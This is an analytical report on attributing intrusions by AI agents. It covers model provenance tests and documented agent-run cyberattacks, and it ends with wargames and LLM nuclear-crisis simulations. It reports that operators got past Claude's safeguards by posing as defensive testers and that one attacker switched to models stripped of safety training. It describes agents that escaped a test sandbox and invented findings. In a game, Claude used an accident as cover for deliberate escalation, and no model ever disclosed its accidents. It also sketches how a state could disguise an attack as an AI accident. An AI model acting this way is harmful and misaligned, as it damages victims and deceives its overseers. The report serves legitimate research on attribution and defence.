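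An intruder's skill can also help narrow down the model. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, whereas the best American models reached step 28.5. In mid-2026, an intrusion well beyond Kimi K3's abilities would have suggested a leading American laboratory's model. But this kind of evidence soon goes out of date. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, so a skill that only a few closed models have may be available to anyone within a year.

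### A statistical test of descent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for whether one model descends from another. The tester needs no access to parameters or training data, only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks a number *T* of short random prompts whose continuation is not obvious. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue it with "be".
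2. The tester sends them to the suspect model, to its suspected parent, and to *m* control models that are similar in purpose to the parent but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect.
3. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the suspected parent produce the same next token, and the corresponding shares μ₁ to μₘ for the suspect and each control.
4. For each control, the null hypothesis is that μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect is no closer to its supposed parent than to that control. A z-test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true proportions were equal.
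5. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the parent only if the evidence rejects every one of these null hypotheses.

With many controls, a comparison might look significant by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and require the *k*th to be at most 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1), where *m* is the number of controls. With ten controls, the smallest must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

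In an invented example, a tester uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 45 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 38 per cent. In its usual form, the z-test divides the difference by √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*), where *p* is the average of the two proportions and *T* is the number of prompts. This gives *z* ≈ 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0007. The other controls agree with the suspect less often, so their p-values are smaller, and the test reports descent. If the suspect had agreed with its supposed parent on only 40 per cent, *z* would be about 0.9 and the p-value about 0.18. The test would then report no descent, which means only that the tester had failed to show it.

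Nikolić and colleagues tested a version of the method that picks the most likely parent from a set of candidates. They ran it on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships (its recall).

The correction controls the risk of wrongly finding that the suspect is unusually similar to the supposed parent, but not the risk that the similarity has another cause, such as shared training data. On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 per cent, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between models not related by descent. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from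 a varied collection, precision fell below 10 per cent.

Heavy retraining can hide a true relationship, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to catch a developer who deliberately alters a model's answers to escape detection. An innocent difference in set-up can also ruin the test. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) repeated the test on 770 pairs of models, querying each model in its recommended format, which was plain text for base models and text laid out as a conversation for finished chat models. At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false positives, the test found 19 per cent of the related pairs, but only 2 per cent of those whose source was a base model. An investigator comparing a published base model with a finished product would face a similar mismatch. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 82 per cent of the related pairs.

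Zhang, Safronov and Martin's own method looks for shared mistakes, as an examiner might to catch students who copied. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model reliably answers wrongly in a way unrelated models seldom do, then checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. It identified 88 per cent of related pairs at the same 1 per cent false-positive rate, but it also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of candidates. An investigator who compared a suspect with 50 unrelated models would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent.

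Investigators can identify a suspect model's origin much more reliably if they obtain its parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares 21 models with the same architecture. On two of its three measures, every pair related by fine-tuning had a p-value close to the smallest number a computer can normally represent, while the p-values for unrelated pairs showed no pattern. *AttnDiff*, which also requires access to a model's internals, gave related models similarity scores above 0.98 and unrelated families scores below 0.22.

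After an intrusion, however, investigators may have neither the parameters nor any way to query the model. In July, Hugging Face had logs of what the agents had done and written. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, studied both this case and the easier one in which the model can be queried. Their method relies on models memorising text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled its training data, an unrelated model's output will not systematically correlate with that order, even if the model was trained on the same documents. Shared data therefore cannot produce a false match, and the p-values are exact.

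When Kuditipudi and colleagues could query the suspect model, they obtained p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. They also found that a public model popular with researchers had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation stated, so documentation can be wrong even when it is written in good faith. When they had only text from the suspect model, they needed either several hundred thousand tokens or retrained copies of the source model for comparison. With or without query access, someone must supply the original training data in the order it was used. The researchers suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. For a Chinese model, American investigators would still depend on a Chinese company for the evidence.

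### Fingerprints that developers embed

Developers can also prepare for questions about a model's origin by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives that response, coincidence is very unlikely, and shared training data alone would not explain it. In this respect, an embedded fingerprint is better evidence than a general resemblance.

But it works only for models that somebody marked before release. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that it also requires changing the model and being able to query the suspect model, so it cannot identify a model from its text alone. Some developers embed a statistical watermark in everything a model writes. This watermark could in principle survive in an agent's logs, but fine-tuning the model often removes it. Nikolić and colleagues note that most such schemes have no guaranteed error rate.

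Embedded fingerprints could cause the kind of error they are meant to prevent. A secret phrase that produces a fixed response is technically a backdoor, and an investigator who found one in a Chinese model might mistake a harmless ownership mark for sabotage. Someone who learned the phrase and the response could also train them into a different model, much as the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a header from a Lazarus program. No such forgery appears to be on record, but a fingerprint is reliable evidence of origin only while the phrase and response stay secret.

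### When suspicion is justified

Customers can have good reason to distrust a foreign model before anything goes wrong. Its developer is in the best position to hide a backdoor and may have to obey its own government. Chinese developers' models also show political censorship that foreign customers did not ask for. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek's censorship appears to be in the model itself rather than an outside filter, so copies of the model would keep it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a relative of Composer 2's base model, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested. A Western product built on a Chinese model could inherit such censorship without its customers knowing where it came from, although further training might weaken it.

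Distrust of this kind is a reason to test a component or to keep it out of a power station, but an accusation of sabotage needs evidence that would be unlikely if the fault were an accident. Investigators could begin by finding where the fault entered, which is easier when the base model is public. If Composer 2 had a fault that Moonshot's published version of Kimi K2.5 did not, Cursor's training or software would be the more likely source. If the base model also had the fault, investigators could check whether unrelated models trained on similar data had it too, which would suggest a problem in the data.

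A fault that appeared only under narrow conditions, worked nearly every time and benefited one identifiable party would be much harder to explain as an accident. The insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibetan customers meets only the first of these criteria at best. It would also be suspicious if a developer gave one customer parameters that differed from the published ones and had no good explanation. Parameters cannot send data by themselves, so if a system sends data abroad, investigators should examine the software around the model and find out who controls the receiving server. Records showing that an employee added the harmful examples to the training data would be even stronger evidence of intent. To blame the state as well, investigators would need evidence that it ordered or backed the act, which no test of the component can provide.

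Some of this work depends on knowing how comparable models normally behave. Khanna complains that CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If so, outsiders have less evidence with which to confirm sound suspicions or dismiss unsound ones. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and that the government needs better evidence. If developers kept signed lists of components, investigators would at least not have to reconstruct a model's ancestry after an incident.

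## Real attacks that use AI agents, and attacks that could be passed off as accidents

Investigators who find AI agents inside a network and suspect an attack may well be right, because governments and criminals do use agents to break into organisations. Those agents leave many of the same traces as the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the evidence that somebody had ordered the harm came mostly from accounts, servers and written instructions, and very little came from what the agents did to their victims.

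### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that customers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

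The operators had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A human chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen credentials. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

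A victim would have seen scanning, stolen passwords and movement between machines, much as Hugging Face did. Claude's mistakes also resembled those of the July agents, which filled logs with made-up text. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

Anthropic had much better evidence of intent than any victim had, because Claude runs on computers Anthropic controls, where it could see what the operators asked for. Humans approved the step from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take, which nobody does in an unintended intrusion. The agents' behaviour was mainly evidence that software had done the work, since Claude carried out several operations a second, faster than anyone could type.

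The published evidence for a state sponsor is much weaker. Anthropic calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, and sees signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. That would fit a large criminal group as well as an intelligence service. Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, which makes scale a weaker sign of a state. The company may have had better evidence that it chose not to reveal, but it published nothing that ties the accounts to the Chinese government.

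Most of the public doubts were about how much of the attack the AI carried out on its own. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor who found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and saw a hybrid operation under human direction. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in AI, thought the account plausible but probably overstated. Neither questioned who was behind the campaign. If they are right, humans did more of the work, which strengthens the case that the attack was deliberate. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case from the policy institute IAPS, adds that the operation's actual impact is unknown.

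### Google's exploit_agent

Fourteen months after Anthropic detected that campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described a set of agents that needed even less supervision. Google's researchers named it exploit_agent. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system watches widely used software for security updates. It compares the code before and after each update, works out which flaw the update repairs, writes an exploit and launches it against machines that have not installed the update. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage.

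Google had no human approvals to cite as evidence of intent, so it had to find that evidence in how someone had set up the system. A configuration file included instructions on where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation". An honest tester might write that too, but the investigators also found victims' data on a server the attackers used and a script that deleted rival hackers' hidden access tools.

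Google's attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and its researchers named no group or state. The comments suggest that somebody involved reads Russian, which is also widely spoken outside Russia. Such comments are easy to fake, as investigators knew from older malware, and a language model can now write them in any language. The stolen data came from French websites in media, entertainment and education. A Russian intelligence service might be interested in French media, but a criminal looking for any site with an unrepaired flaw might also have attacked these websites.

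### BOSSAI and Taiwan's emergency services

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, an investigation the security company published on 4 November 2026, describes how one Taiwan-based operator used an attack system of that name, with 12 agents, to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents stole data from, or gained access to, about ten of the organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). Taiwan was the main target. The agents copied emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei and probed the national disaster-response centre and the fire departments of five cities.

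Acronis did not accuse Beijing. It could not tell whether the operator had any affiliation, and it presumed that he wanted money. But anyone who knew only the list of targets would have had good reason to suspect Beijing, because a military planner preparing for a war over Taiwan might want to know how the island's ambulances and fire engines work.

Twelve days later, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced an unexpected commercial motive. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that the authorities suspect three people of selling details of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could then approach the families before their competitors did. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026) reports that in September the police had caught a man who falsely told bereaved families that a public agency had sent him to arrange the funeral, and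 they wanted to know how he was learning of deaths so quickly. Unusual connections to the fire service's systems, together with other digital evidence, led them to three men with technical backgrounds.

Acronis got its evidence from the attacker's own server, which at first looked like a badly configured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the attacker's commands and his conversations with the agents. Acronis is highly confident that he worked alone from the city of Hualien. The authorities also searched addresses in the Hualien area, but they suspect three people. Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown that all three took part in every attack. Nobody has been convicted in the case so far.

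The conversations are unusually strong evidence of intent. Commercial models helped the operator build his system but refused to attack, and several asked him to prove that his requests were legal. He switched to models that he ran himself and that had their safety training removed. That switch would make it hard for him to claim later that his agents had acted on their own.

The agents reported flaws that did not exist, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it to be outside their assignment. An outsider who saw only this behaviour might have mistaken the operation for a clumsy but well-meant security test.

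### From a language to a government

News coverage can blur the difference between people who speak a country's language and that country's government. Google wrote about Russian-speaking operators, but the headline of Stevenson (2026), published the next day, was *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*. A reader could easily take "Russian AI bots" to mean the Russian government's bots.

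Something similar may have happened with an attack on Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the digital ministry blamed "overseas hackers". On the same day, TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* said that "China launched" what seems to be the same attack. The Financial Times had covered the attack before the ministry spoke, so TechRadar may have drawn on more than the ministry's statement. But evidence that the hackers were Chinese would not show that China's government sent them.

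Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker, known by the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, who gave orders over Telegram to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent found targets and started attacks by itself. Neither the attacker's language nor the choice of a Chinese model is evidence that a government ordered the attacks, though both could easily be mistaken for it. A Chinese speaker has obvious reasons to pick a Chinese model, so the model adds little to what the language already suggests.

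### How common are attacks by agents?

Attacks of this kind are spreading. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). An online malware catalogue lists 37 separate groups or clusters of activity under the misuse report that Anthropic published that month. In November, *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026) described the first such attacks reported there. For hacking in general, Otto reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers were exploiting before the software's makers knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

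Using AI "in some capacity" includes writing deceptive emails, so these figures do not measure how many intrusions agents carry out. Nobody appears to have published numbers that would let investigators compare attacks by agents with accidents. Still, the trend is clear enough that an investigator who finds an unknown agent in a network should start with a higher prior probability of attack than in 2024.

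Even if an unexplained intrusion by an agent becomes more likely to be an attack, a state may not be more likely to be responsible. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that agents are giving weaker groups abilities that once set governments apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 of every 100 such intrusions are attacks, and that states order 20 of those 40. If criminals then get better tools, attacks could rise to 70 of every 100 while states still order only 20.

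General alarm about AI attacks can also lead people to suspect malice behind ordinary faults. In November 2026, outages disrupted aviation, communications and technology services in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, who questioned the official explanations. "I believe that in the coming period, we will uncover evidence showing malicious intent," he said. He may be right, and he did not name a state, but he announced a conclusion before he had the evidence for it.

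### Accident as a cover story

The July intrusion at Hugging Face made "our AI did it" a believable explanation, and therefore a useful excuse for someone who ordered an attack. No public case of a government using this excuse for a cyberattack seems to exist yet.

Such a cover story would not be hard to prepare. An intelligence service could have a friendly company run a security test in a poorly secured sandbox. The company's instructions would describe an authorised exercise, and its agents would reach the service's intended target, apparently by accident. If investigators traced the agents, the company could apologise and hand over the transcripts.

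To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators in Anthropic's case told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. The transcripts could also have helped them pass the attack off as an accident. Greater autonomy makes this easier, because a state that gives more of the work to agents needs fewer people who know the plan and leaves fewer human commands for investigators to find.

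Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, nobody can fairly be held responsible, because the programmers did not choose the act, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If he is right, a state could use such weapons to avoid responsibility. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is answerable for its own agencies' conduct even when they exceed their authority, so an army that blamed its AI would probably gain little legally. To hold a state responsible for a private company's conduct, somebody generally has to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled it, so a government that wanted deniability would have good reason to use a company.

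### What the two errors cost

Investigators who guard against false accusation will let some guilty states go, and those who guard against false exoneration will accuse some innocent ones. The balance depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a state ordered the harm, *A* the cost of accusing it falsely and *E* the cost of wrongly clearing it. Accusing is the cheaper choice on average when

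*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as *p* > *A* / (*A* + *E*)

If a false accusation would do nine times as much damage as a false exoneration, a government should accuse only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. If the two would do equal damage, being more than 50 per cent sure is enough.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article on future agents that could run whole hacking campaigns, gives a reason to set *A* very high. It warns that other states could misread an operation that spreads too far as an attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. A crisis could then begin before anyone could clarify what was intended. The article argues that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because humans were in charge and could call an operation off.

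In 2020, Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky built a mathematical model of a defender who cannot be sure which of several rivals has attacked. They found that seeking too much certainty about the culprit can weaken deterrence against future attacks, but that reducing false alarms strengthens it. A defender can therefore get better at recognising accidents without becoming easier to attack.

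The excuse also becomes less convincing as more attackers use it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evidence before any explanation puts the probability of attack at 50 per cent. Honest operators say "our AI did it" in 90 per cent of accidents, and attackers say it in 10 per cent of attacks. The explanation should then lower the probability of attack to 10 per cent. If attackers notice that it works and start offering it in 80 per cent of attacks, it lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent. Investigators then have less reason to believe honest operators too.

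Governments can avoid part of this dilemma by making operators pay for the damage whether or not anybody ordered it. Operators then have less reason to pass off an attack as an accident, because doing so saves them no money, and the victim does not have to prove intent. But heavy penalties could also discourage honest companies from coming forward as OpenAI did.

### What would be expensive to fake

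An honest operator can best show that an incident was an accident with the evidence that would be hardest for a dishonest operator to fake. Apologies and transcripts in which the agent talks about passing a test are easy to fake, so they are almost useless as evidence.

The full set of test runs is much better evidence of an accident than a single transcript. OpenAI could show investigators the agents that never joined the attack on Hugging Face, as well as earlier misbehaviour on its own network. Real accidents tend to come with pointless and embarrassing failures like these. An attacker faking an accident could easily invent one tidy transcript, but would have to pay for thousands of real runs and hope that enough of them reached the chosen target. Fabricating the runs would cost less, so the strength of this evidence depends on how sure investigators can be that nobody altered the records.

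An operator can also let outsiders repeat the test. If the same model with the same instructions breaks out again and looks for the same sort of data, the accident becomes easier to believe. An operator whose staff had secretly steered the agents would struggle to reproduce the result without that steering. But a state with its own laboratory could train a model to seek out the target, and investigators might not find evidence of that training in the model's parameters.

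Giving up what the agents took is another step a spy would be reluctant to take. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face's credentials, they asked the company to replace them. A spy who did that would lose the access the operation was meant to gain. In Anthropic's case, the operators apparently passed their access on to colleagues instead. Returning stolen documents is weaker evidence, since a spy can keep a copy, so investigators may have to wait to see whether anybody uses the contents.

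The timing of a disclosure matters for the same reason. An operator who warns a victim that has noticed nothing gives up a good chance of never being caught. Operators have much less to lose by confessing after investigators have found their servers, and a spy who already has the documents may not mind confessing.

An attack disguised as an accident would be hardest to detect if the attacker arranged a real accident. A state could give agents a task they could complete only with data from a rival's server, leave the sandbox open and never order an attack. All the records would be genuine, and repeating the test would give the same result. Investigators would have to ask who designed the task, why it needed that particular data, and whether anyone had warned that the sandbox was open. They could also look at the operator's other accidents. If one accident in twenty hits a target that a foreign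 intelligence service would want, three such hits in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 times, provided the accidents were independent. They might not be, since a laboratory that keeps running the same flawed test may keep hitting the same kind of target. Investigators would also need to know about the accidents that hit nothing of value, which the operator has less reason to report and outsiders are less likely to notice.

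## How decision-makers read ambiguous AI incidents in exercises and simulations

The damage from a false accusation would depend partly on how officials act once they believe it. There appears to be no public case yet of a government blaming another state for an AI accident, so the evidence comes from exercises, simulations and surveys in which people or AI models respond to invented incidents.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

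In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began asking groups of officials and analysts what they would advise the president to do about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this two-hour exercise, each with different players.

Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied by group, with one official and 11 analysts in the third and only officials in the fourth. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

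In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and the government was struggling to work out who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the government had established that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

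All four groups discussed who was most likely responsible, and China's possible involvement was a central question. But Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected China, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI, so the exercise cannot show how often people mistake an AI failure for a state's attack. The scenario may also have encouraged players to suspect states, because in the first turn the government was considering military options against "implicated state actors". But it was also considering how to contain AI agents, so the correct answer was among the possibilities from the start. Hugging Face's investigators had no such hint in July 2026, and the hypotheses they published did not include the correct one.

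Defence planners may have the same gap. In the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that traditional planning concentrates on human adversaries, whether states or other groups, and overlooks the possibility of a powerful AI system acting by itself.

The exercise is much better evidence of what could happen if decision-makers misidentified the cause. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would have wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. For an attack by terrorists, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

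The players recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. A government that mobilised in the first week would have been threatening the country whose help it needed in the second. If its accusation was false, it would have lost that help as well as facing any retaliation.

Players also found it difficult to wait for better evidence. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. An AI failure could create the same pressure even if nobody was sure who was behind it, because agents may keep acting for days while investigators work.

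Correctly identifying an uncontrolled AI would still have left a risk of confrontation. Players worried that China or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and they asked for ways to deter this. China could easily have mistaken such measures for a sign that the United States blamed it for the attack.

Some of the players' responses made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a faster way to trace an AI agent's owner and to find out whether an attack was an accident. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would help show whether better evidence changes their decisions.

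RAND did not run a version in which human error or a mechanical fault caused the same deaths, so the exercise does not test whether AI failures are especially prone to misreading. It does show that experienced people thought they would need to know who was responsible before they could choose a response.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) counted how often accidents happened in a crisis and examined how the other side interpreted them. But the players were language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

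The models chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn had three phases:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides chose their moves at the same time, so neither could see the other's first. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

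Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. They could happen only when a model chose a nuclear option, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. An accident replaced the model's choice with an action one to three steps more aggressive. The model that had the accident was told that the action was unintended, but its opponent was shown only the action.

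The 46 accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about them, but none ever did. Payne reports that the opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

He supports this with quotations but doesn't say how often it happens, and the quotations are weaker evidence than they first appear. In one, Gemini wrote after an accident that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 1 in 450. Gemini may have misread the latest move, but it had good reason to think that most of the others were deliberate. Claude often did more than it had announced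 once a crisis turned nuclear.

Across all of Payne's games, models went well beyond their announced intentions about 105 times. If that count includes accidental escalations, as it seems to, accidents explain at most 46 of these cases, or 44 per cent. On this rough calculation, a surprise was more likely to be deliberate than accidental, so the models had some reason to be suspicious. But a model that gave no weight to accidents was ignoring a real possibility, especially if it had already had an accident itself.

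The models also had little reason to admit to an accident, since the more aggressive move could gain them territory. Some tried to exploit the confusion. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its opponent "may interpret this as part of a calculated escalation strategy", which would give Claude cover for a deliberate nuclear move. A real government might hope for a similar advantage, but unlike a language model in a game, it would also have to consider the risk of being destroyed.

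A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the simulation could only make a crisis worse. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into that outcome. Both games then ended, so nobody could explain or respond. The criticism is sound, but it weakens claims about how aggressive the models are more than it weakens the finding about misreading, because an accident that made a move milder would not have tested whether an opponent mistook it for aggression.

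The result matters mainly for governments that use AI models as advisers. An official who asks a model to interpret a rival's sudden move may receive a confident account of the rival's intentions that leaves out the possibility of a malfunction. Other experiments give reasons to be careful with such advice. Payne summarises a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another 2024 experiment in which all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

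All of these models are now old, and 21 games are too few to give reliable rates. Payne also didn't vary the cause of the accidents to compare an AI failure with, say, a broken radio or a disobedient officer. His study, like RAND's, therefore can't show whether AI failures are more prone than others to being misread as hostile intent.

### Experiments with human decision-makers

Only one of the experiments with human subjects described here directly compares an AI accident with a human one. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts, one of which concerned an accident in which a rival country's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

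This supports part of the argument that AI failures are especially dangerous, because the respondents were harsher towards a machine's error than towards a person's. But they were told that the event was an accident and which country's weapon was responsible. The experiment is therefore evidence that people may punish AI accidents more severely, not that they are more likely to mistake them for attacks or blame the wrong country.

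The experts may have considered the rival reckless for using such a weapon at all. Another American survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that people's attitudes towards autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether they believe these weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. The study measured attitudes to the weapons, not to retaliation, so it only makes this explanation plausible. If this explanation is right, better evidence that an event was an accident might not calm a crisis much, because the victim would still be angry that the rival deployed the system.

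In the other experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. This caution might stop a government from acting on an AI analysis that wrongly identified an accident as an attack. It could also lead officials to reject a correct warning, so distrusting AI more would not necessarily make their judgements more accurate.

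Officials may also trust an AI adviser too much. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that automation bias, in which people surrender their judgement to a machine, could affect users of automated systems in a crisis. Whether an official trusts an AI adviser too much or too little may depend on the person and the system.

In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues that technologies that keep soldiers away from the front can limit escalation in confrontations between states, partly because a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. An article on The Forge, an Australian military website, contrasts his findings with a report that considered automated systems likely to cause escalation, and notes that the report's analysis was largely conceptual and lacked real cases to support it.

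A drone being shot down is very different from a drone killing foreign soldiers by mistake. The number of deaths may matter more than whether a machine was involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's comparison is useful because American troops died in both versions of their accident.

Breaking Defense reports that the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about accidents between uncrewed craft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for their drones and unmanned vessels even if China refused to do so or broke its promises. This conclusion is about preventing accidents and the escalation that might follow, and it does not show how often the players would have mistaken an accident for an attack.

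In another set of games, the Center for Strategic and International Studies varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI capabilities. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that information about these capabilities will influence how states manage escalation. A victim that knows a rival's system is unreliable might more readily believe that an incident was an accident, although governments have reasons to keep such weaknesses secret.

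To test whether AI failures are especially easy to misread, researchers could show officials the same ambiguous incident but tell one group that its immediate cause was an AI agent, another that it was a human contractor, and a third that it was a mechanical breakdown. No group would learn whether anyone had ordered the harm. The researchers would first ask how likely it was that a foreign state was responsible, and then what the government should do, to separate mistaken beliefs about the culprit from a wish to punish.

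No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials blame a state more often when an incident involves an AI agent than when it involves a human contractor. Such an experiment would need far more people than a typical wargame. Suppose 30 per cent of officials blamed a state when a human contractor was involved, and 40 per cent when an AI agent was. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. That is seven times the number who played in all four of RAND's runs.

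A difference between the groups would not necessarily be an error, because officials should be more suspicious of an agent if states use agents for attacks more often than they use contractors. The experiment would have to tell respondents how common attacks and accidents were in each case, or hold those rates equal.

### Would governments show the same restraint?

Suspecting the wrong state does not necessarily lead to fighting. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that accidents have often increased tensions between countries "but have not led to escalation". Their claim is about military accidents in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI, but it is a strong reason to doubt that one misread malfunction would usually start a war.

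States have generally shown restraint after cyberattacks too, as the Just Security article on future hacking agents acknowledges. US prosecutors blamed a foreign military for both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer and brought criminal charges, but the United States did not respond with open military force. If a government wrongly blamed a rival for a similar AI failure, the result might be a diplomatic protest or an unjust indictment. Either would be harmful, but much less serious than the mobilisation that RAND's players discussed.

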